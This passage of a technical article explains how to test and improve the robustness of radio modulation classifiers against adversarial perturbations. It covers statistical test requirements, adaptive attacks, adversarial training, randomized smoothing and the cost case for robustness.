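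| Budget | Up to −20 dB relative to the signal, at the receiver |
| Floor | At least 80 percent correct under attack, for each modulation |
| Permitted drop | At most 10 points below clean accuracy, for each modulation |
| Test set | 1,000 new recordings of each modulation, 10 dB above the noise, which the supplier has not seen |
| Refusals to answer | Count as errors, with or without an attack |

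In *Examining Machine Learning for 5G and Beyond through an Adversarial Lens*, Usama, Mitra and colleagues (2020) took the eight modulations from a standard public data set. They left out its three analogue modulations because mobile standards have been digital since 2G.

The requirement specifies new recordings because the supplier may have trained on the public data. That data is also less suitable for testing because its windows overlap. According to *Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), a new 128-sample window starts every 64 samples, so neighbouring windows share half their content. If engineers split the windows at random, half of a test signal could also be in the training set.

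### What 820 correct answers show

Suppose a supplier delivers a classifier with a denoiser that cleans up each signal before classification. The supplier reports that the classifier correctly labelled 900 of 1,000 16-QAM signals without an attack and 820 under a standard attack. Accuracy under attack is 82 percent, a drop of 8 percentage points, so the classifier seems to pass.

A different 1,000 signals would have given a slightly different result. At 95 percent confidence, the uncertainty is

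1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 / 1,000) = 0.024,

or 2.4 points either way. The true figure could be anywhere from 79.6 to 84.4 percent, so the test has not quite established that the classifier meets the floor. With about 1,420 signals and the same 82 percent, the lower end would reach 80. The drop is easier to confirm. The attack changed 80 of 1,000 answers from right to wrong, which puts the drop between 6.3 and 9.7 points.

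Setting a separate floor for each of the eight modulations makes a system more likely to fail the test by chance. Even if the true accuracy under attack were 82 percent for every modulation, the chance that at least one scored below 80 percent in the test would be roughly one in three. A supplier should therefore aim well above the floor, and the contract should specify what happens if a modulation narrowly misses it.

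A weak attack can miss harmful perturbations, and testing more signals does not correct for this. Apart from sampling error, the measured 82 percent is therefore an upper bound on the true accuracy under attack.

Testers can tighten the bound by running several attacks and counting a signal as correct only if the classifier gets it right under all of them. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 signals right without an attack, and two attacks each fool it on 80 of those 900. Its accuracy is 82 percent under either attack alone, but 74 percent under the combined test if the attacks fool it on different signals.

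### Hidden gradients and adaptive attacks

Most of these attacks use the gradient, which shows how the model's loss (its measure of error) responds to a small change in each input number. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, changing every number by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and shrinks the perturbation whenever it exceeds the budget. PGD is usually stronger because it recalculates the direction after each step.

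Both methods need a useful gradient. Suppose the supplier's denoiser rounds every number to the nearest 0.1. A tiny change in the input then usually leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The classifier looks robust, even though many harmful perturbations may exist.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The inventors of these defences had claimed that they worked against attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven of the nine relied on hidden gradients of some kind, and the paper's new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially.

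For a step like rounding, the attacker runs the real denoiser forwards but calculates the gradient as if the denoiser's output equalled its input. This gives an approximate direction, which is usually good enough over many iterations. If a defence makes random changes to the input, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

The same work lists five signs that hidden gradients may be distorting a test:

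- A one-step attack does more damage than a many-step one.
- An attacker who knows nothing about the model does better than one who knows everything.
- An attack with no power limit fails to bring accuracy down to zero.
- Random search finds harmful perturbations where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

Suppose an independent tester repeats the 16-QAM test with an attack that takes the denoiser into account, and the number of correct answers falls from 820 to 540. The supplier's figure was accurate for an attacker who doesn't know about the denoiser, but the requirement specifies one who does.

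An adaptive attack is one designed around a particular defence, and it is easy to design a poor one. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues studied 13 published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Almost all the original papers had included adaptive attacks, yet the team substantially reduced the accuracy of every defence, and most were no better than having no defence. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, and no single strategy would have worked against all 13 defences. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

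A standard set of attacks such as AutoAttack is therefore only a starting point. Under the contract, an independent tester should get the model, the denoiser's code and enough time to design an attack against them.

In *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers*, Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic (2026) represent each radio signal with entries from a learned codebook, hoping to discard the adversarial perturbation along with other fine detail. They report that this makes classification significantly more robust to FGSM and PGD attacks.

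In one version of their defence, a separate model rebuilds the signal from the codebook before classification. The attack formulas use the gradient of the classifier alone, so they don't represent an attacker who knows about the whole defence. In another version, the codebook is inside the classifier under attack. Replacing a value with a codebook entry is a form of rounding, so a tester should check for the five signs before relying on the result.

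### Adversarial training step by step

With a true figure of 54 percent at best, the supplier has to improve the classifier. The usual method is adversarial training, which aims to find

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ within the budget of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where θ stands for the model's parameters and L for the loss. The maximum represents an attacker who chooses the worst perturbation for each signal, and the minimum represents an engineer who chooses parameters to make that worst case as mild as possible. In practice, training alternates between the two:

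1. Take a batch of training signals with their correct labels.
2. Keep the parameters fixed and use an attack such as PGD to search for the perturbation that raises the loss most on each signal.
3. Keep those perturbations fixed and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the loss.
4. Repeat with another batch, computing new perturbations for the new parameters.

Suppose there were only two possible settings of the parameters and two possible perturbations, with these losses.

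| | No attack | Perturbation 1 | Perturbation 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Setting B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Ordinary training would choose A because its loss is lower without an attack. Adversarial training would choose B, even though its loss on clean signals is higher. But if the attack in step 2 overlooked perturbation 2, A's worst case would appear to be 0.3, and adversarial training would choose A instead. Tramèr and colleagues found that this happens in practice: many defences that combined adversarial training with another method were less robust than adversarial training alone.

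Searching for perturbations with a ten-step attack adds ten gradient calculations to each update, so adversarial training needs about 11 times as much computation as standard training. It can also expose more of the training data, as described earlier.

### From beam prediction to newer defences

*Security Concerns on Machine Learning Solutions for 6G Networks* (2021) describes an early use of adversarial training for 6G. The defended model is a small neural network that uses signals from the user's device to predict which beams base stations should use. The researchers trained it on FGSM attacks and tested it only against FGSM, which they acknowledge as a threat to the study's validity.

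The table gives the achievable data rate, where higher is better, for an outdoor street scenario and an indoor room. The budget limits how much each input number can change.

| Budget | Outdoor, undefended | Outdoor, defended | Indoor, undefended | Indoor, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.12 | 3.01 | 9.80 | 9.84 |
| 0.02 | 3.04 | 2.85 | 9.46 | 9.57 |
| 0.07 | 2.82 | 2.83 | 8.84 | 9.02 |
| 0.50 | 2.57 | 2.84 | 8.61 | 9.77 |

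Outdoors, the defended network did worse than the undefended one at every tested budget up to 0.05. The researchers count an attack as successful if the outdoor rate falls below 2.86. The defended network's rate was already 2.853 at a budget of 0.02, whereas the undefended network stayed above 2.86 until the budget reached 0.06. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the defence raises the budget an attacker needs.

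The indoor results show one of the five warning signs. The defended network's rate rises from 9.02 to 9.77 as the budget grows from 0.07 to 0.50. A larger budget can't make the best attack weaker, so the high figure probably means that FGSM worked badly at that strength. The defence helped more clearly in a third scenario, where the defended network's rate stayed above the study's limit up to a budget of 0.20, while the undefended network had fallen below its limit at 0.05.

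Newer studies of modulation classifiers use more attacks. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) uses five, including PGD, PGD with momentum, and the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. The classifier in *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (2025) was about 13 percent more accurate under PGD than one with ordinary adversarial training when the perturbation was 10 dB below the noise.

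Liu and colleagues compared PGD adversarial training with a denoiser trained only on clean signals and random noise. In relative terms, the denoiser's accuracy was 10.2 percent higher on clean signals and at least 20.6 percent higher under PGD attacks. It was at least 39.7 percent higher under strong attacks of types not used in the adversarial training.

Before relying on these figures, a buyer should find out whether the attacks took the denoiser into account. Against three attacks, including C&W, the defence worked better the less the denoiser altered the signal. This may be because the perturbations pushed signals only just across the decision boundary of the classifier without the denoiser, so a slight correction brought them back. An adaptive attacker would keep adjusting the perturbation until the classifier misclassified the signal even after denoising.

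### Detecting attacked signals

The supplier could add a detector for attacked signals instead of making the classifier more robust. Suppose the detector catches 90 percent of attacked signals and wrongly flags 2 percent of clean ones. If an attacker perturbs 100 of 10,000 signals, the detector raises 90 correct alarms and 198 false ones, so more than two thirds of the alarms are false.

Under the sample requirement, this detector would lower the classifier's score because a refusal counts as an error. False alarms would reduce clean accuracy from 90 to about 88 percent, and catching attacks would not raise accuracy under attack. An operator with staff to examine suspicious signals might want to accept refusals under attack and set a separate limit on false alarms. However, a refusal might still suit the owner of an illegal transmitter, since the monitor hasn't identified the signal.

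Detectors also need adaptive tests. Tramèr and colleagues describe an attack that perturbs an input until the network's internal values resemble those for a normal input from another class. A detector that looks for unusual internal values may then miss the attack.

### A guarantee from added noise

Attacks give an upper bound on accuracy under attack. Randomised smoothing can provide a lower one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, make many copies of an input, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each, classify the copies and take the majority vote. If the classifier gives the winning label with probability p, which must be above one half, no perturbation shorter than

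R = s × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the vote. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and length means the square root of the perturbation's total energy.

A perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, the classifier's errors all lie beyond a flat boundary and the perturbation pushes the cloud straight towards it. A shift of length d then reduces the winning label's probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/s). If p is 0.99, a shift of s reduces it to 0.91, a shift of 2s to 0.63, and a shift of 2.33s to 0.50. The vote can change at that point, so the radius is 2.33s.

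A signal of 128 sample pairs contains 256 real numbers, so the added noise has an average energy of 256s². A perturbation of length 2.33s has an energy of about 5.4s². The guarantee therefore covers perturbations with up to about 2 percent (−16.7 dB) of the added noise's energy.

To cover the −20 dB budget in the sample requirement, the added noise must have almost half the signal's power (about 3.3 dB below it). The classifier would have to label 99 percent of such noisy copies correctly. That may be possible for QPSK, but 16-QAM and 64-QAM are hard to tell apart with so much noise. Accepting a p of 0.90 would not help, because the radius would shrink to 1.28s and the noise would have to be stronger than the signal to cover the same budget.

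Kim and colleagues applied smoothing to a modulation classifier and note that it adds only slightly to the noise already in received signals. This holds for small budgets, but in the sample requirement the added noise would be almost five times as strong as the receiver's own.

The tester also has to estimate p from a limited number of copies. Even if every copy gets the same label, the tester needs 688 of them to be 99.9 percent confident that p is at least 0.99. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image, which took 15 seconds for a small photograph and 110 seconds for a large one. Certification is therefore better suited to testing than to live use.

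Live predictions need fewer copies, but the smoothed classifier abstains when the vote is too close. On large photographs, it abstained 12 percent of the time with 100 copies and 1 percent with 10,000. An attacker could cause close votes, and the sample requirement would count each abstention as an error.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues combined smoothing with a filter that removes high frequencies. Clean radio signals have most of their energy at low frequencies, while FGSM and PGD perturbations are more spread out, so the filter removes a larger share of the perturbation than of the signal. An attacker who knows about the filter could avoid this by concentrating the perturbation at low frequencies. The certificate from smoothing would still hold, because it covers every perturbation within the certified radius, whatever its frequency.

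### When robustness is worth its price

Meeting the requirement costs computing time and usually some clean accuracy. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should not pay this price. Their model assumes that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds and that attacks on a robust one have no effect. If an ordinary model is 95 percent accurate and attackers target 1 percent of its inputs, its overall accuracy is

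0.95 × 0.99 = 94.05 percent.

A robust model is worth having only if its accuracy is above that figure, so it can lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. If attackers target 10 percent of inputs, the threshold falls to 85.5 percent.

Errors under attack may also do more harm than ordinary ones. If each costs k times as much and attackers target a share p of inputs, the robust model's accuracy must exceed

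A × (1 − p) / (1 − p + kp),

where A is the ordinary model's clean accuracy. With A at 95 percent, the break-even accuracies are as follows.

| Inputs attacked | Equal cost | 10 times the cost | 100 times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 94.9 | 94.1 | 86.4 |
| 1 percent | 94.05 | 86.3 | 47.3 |
| 10 percent | 85.5 | 45.0 | 7.8 |

The last figure is below 12.5 percent, the accuracy expected from guessing at random among eight modulations. When attacks are common and very damaging, even a poor model is better than one that always fails under attack. In the top left of the table, robustness justifies hardly any loss of accuracy. The assumptions favour the robust model, so in practice it would have to do better than these figures suggest.

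Raff and colleagues also say that robust training can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation. That seems too high for a small modulation classifier. Ten-step adversarial training takes about 11 times as much, and Liu and colleagues ran all their experiments on one workstation. Suppose a robust model costs an extra $10,000 and is 94.5 percent accurate, 0.45 points above break-even. It avoids 4,500 errors over a million signals, so it pays for itself if each error costs more than about $2.20.

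Sanon and colleagues apply this argument to 6G. They conclude that it is often more practical to maximise ordinary accuracy than robustness, and that operators should concentrate on realistic attacks. For example, they classify FGSM and universal perturbations as realistic, and DeepFool, which searches for small perturbations, as unrealistic.

Setting priorities makes sense, but the paper's classification is not a good guide for testing. The paper calls DeepFool unrealistic partly because it needs access to the model and does not aim for a particular wrong label. Yet it also lists FGSM as needing access to the model and describes universal perturbations as non-targeted. A tester uses these algorithms to find out how badly a model can fail, so a slow algorithm that finds worse failures is useful even if no attacker would run it.

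Raff and colleagues recommend cheaper protections, such as requiring users to register or checking a random sample of predictions. Registration can help protect the steering model, but not a modulation classifier that anyone with a transmitter can reach. They do recommend robust models for products that attackers can take apart and study, which would include a classifier in a receiver that anyone can buy.

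The cost argument's main weakness is that it treats the attack rate as fixed, although attackers choose when to strike. If someone attacks every signal for about seven hours, or one percent of a month, and none at other times, an ordinary model and a robust one that is 94.05 percent accurate have the same monthly accuracy. But under the argument's assumptions, the ordinary model gets every signal wrong during the attack. Past data can't rule out such an attack. If 300 random checks find no attacks, the operator can be 95 percent confident that the rate was below about 1 percent, but the rate could still rise to 100 percent the next day.

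This kind of calculation is more useful for finding the attack rate at which a robust model becomes worthwhile. That rate was about 24 percent in the earlier comparison between Model P, which was more accurate without an attack, and Model R, which was more robust. An attacker would have to transmit for about 174 hours in a 30-day month to reach that rate against a monthly chart of spectrum use, and may not find the chart worth the effort. But if a sensor has to recognise a passing radar within a minute, the attacker needs to transmit for only that minute.
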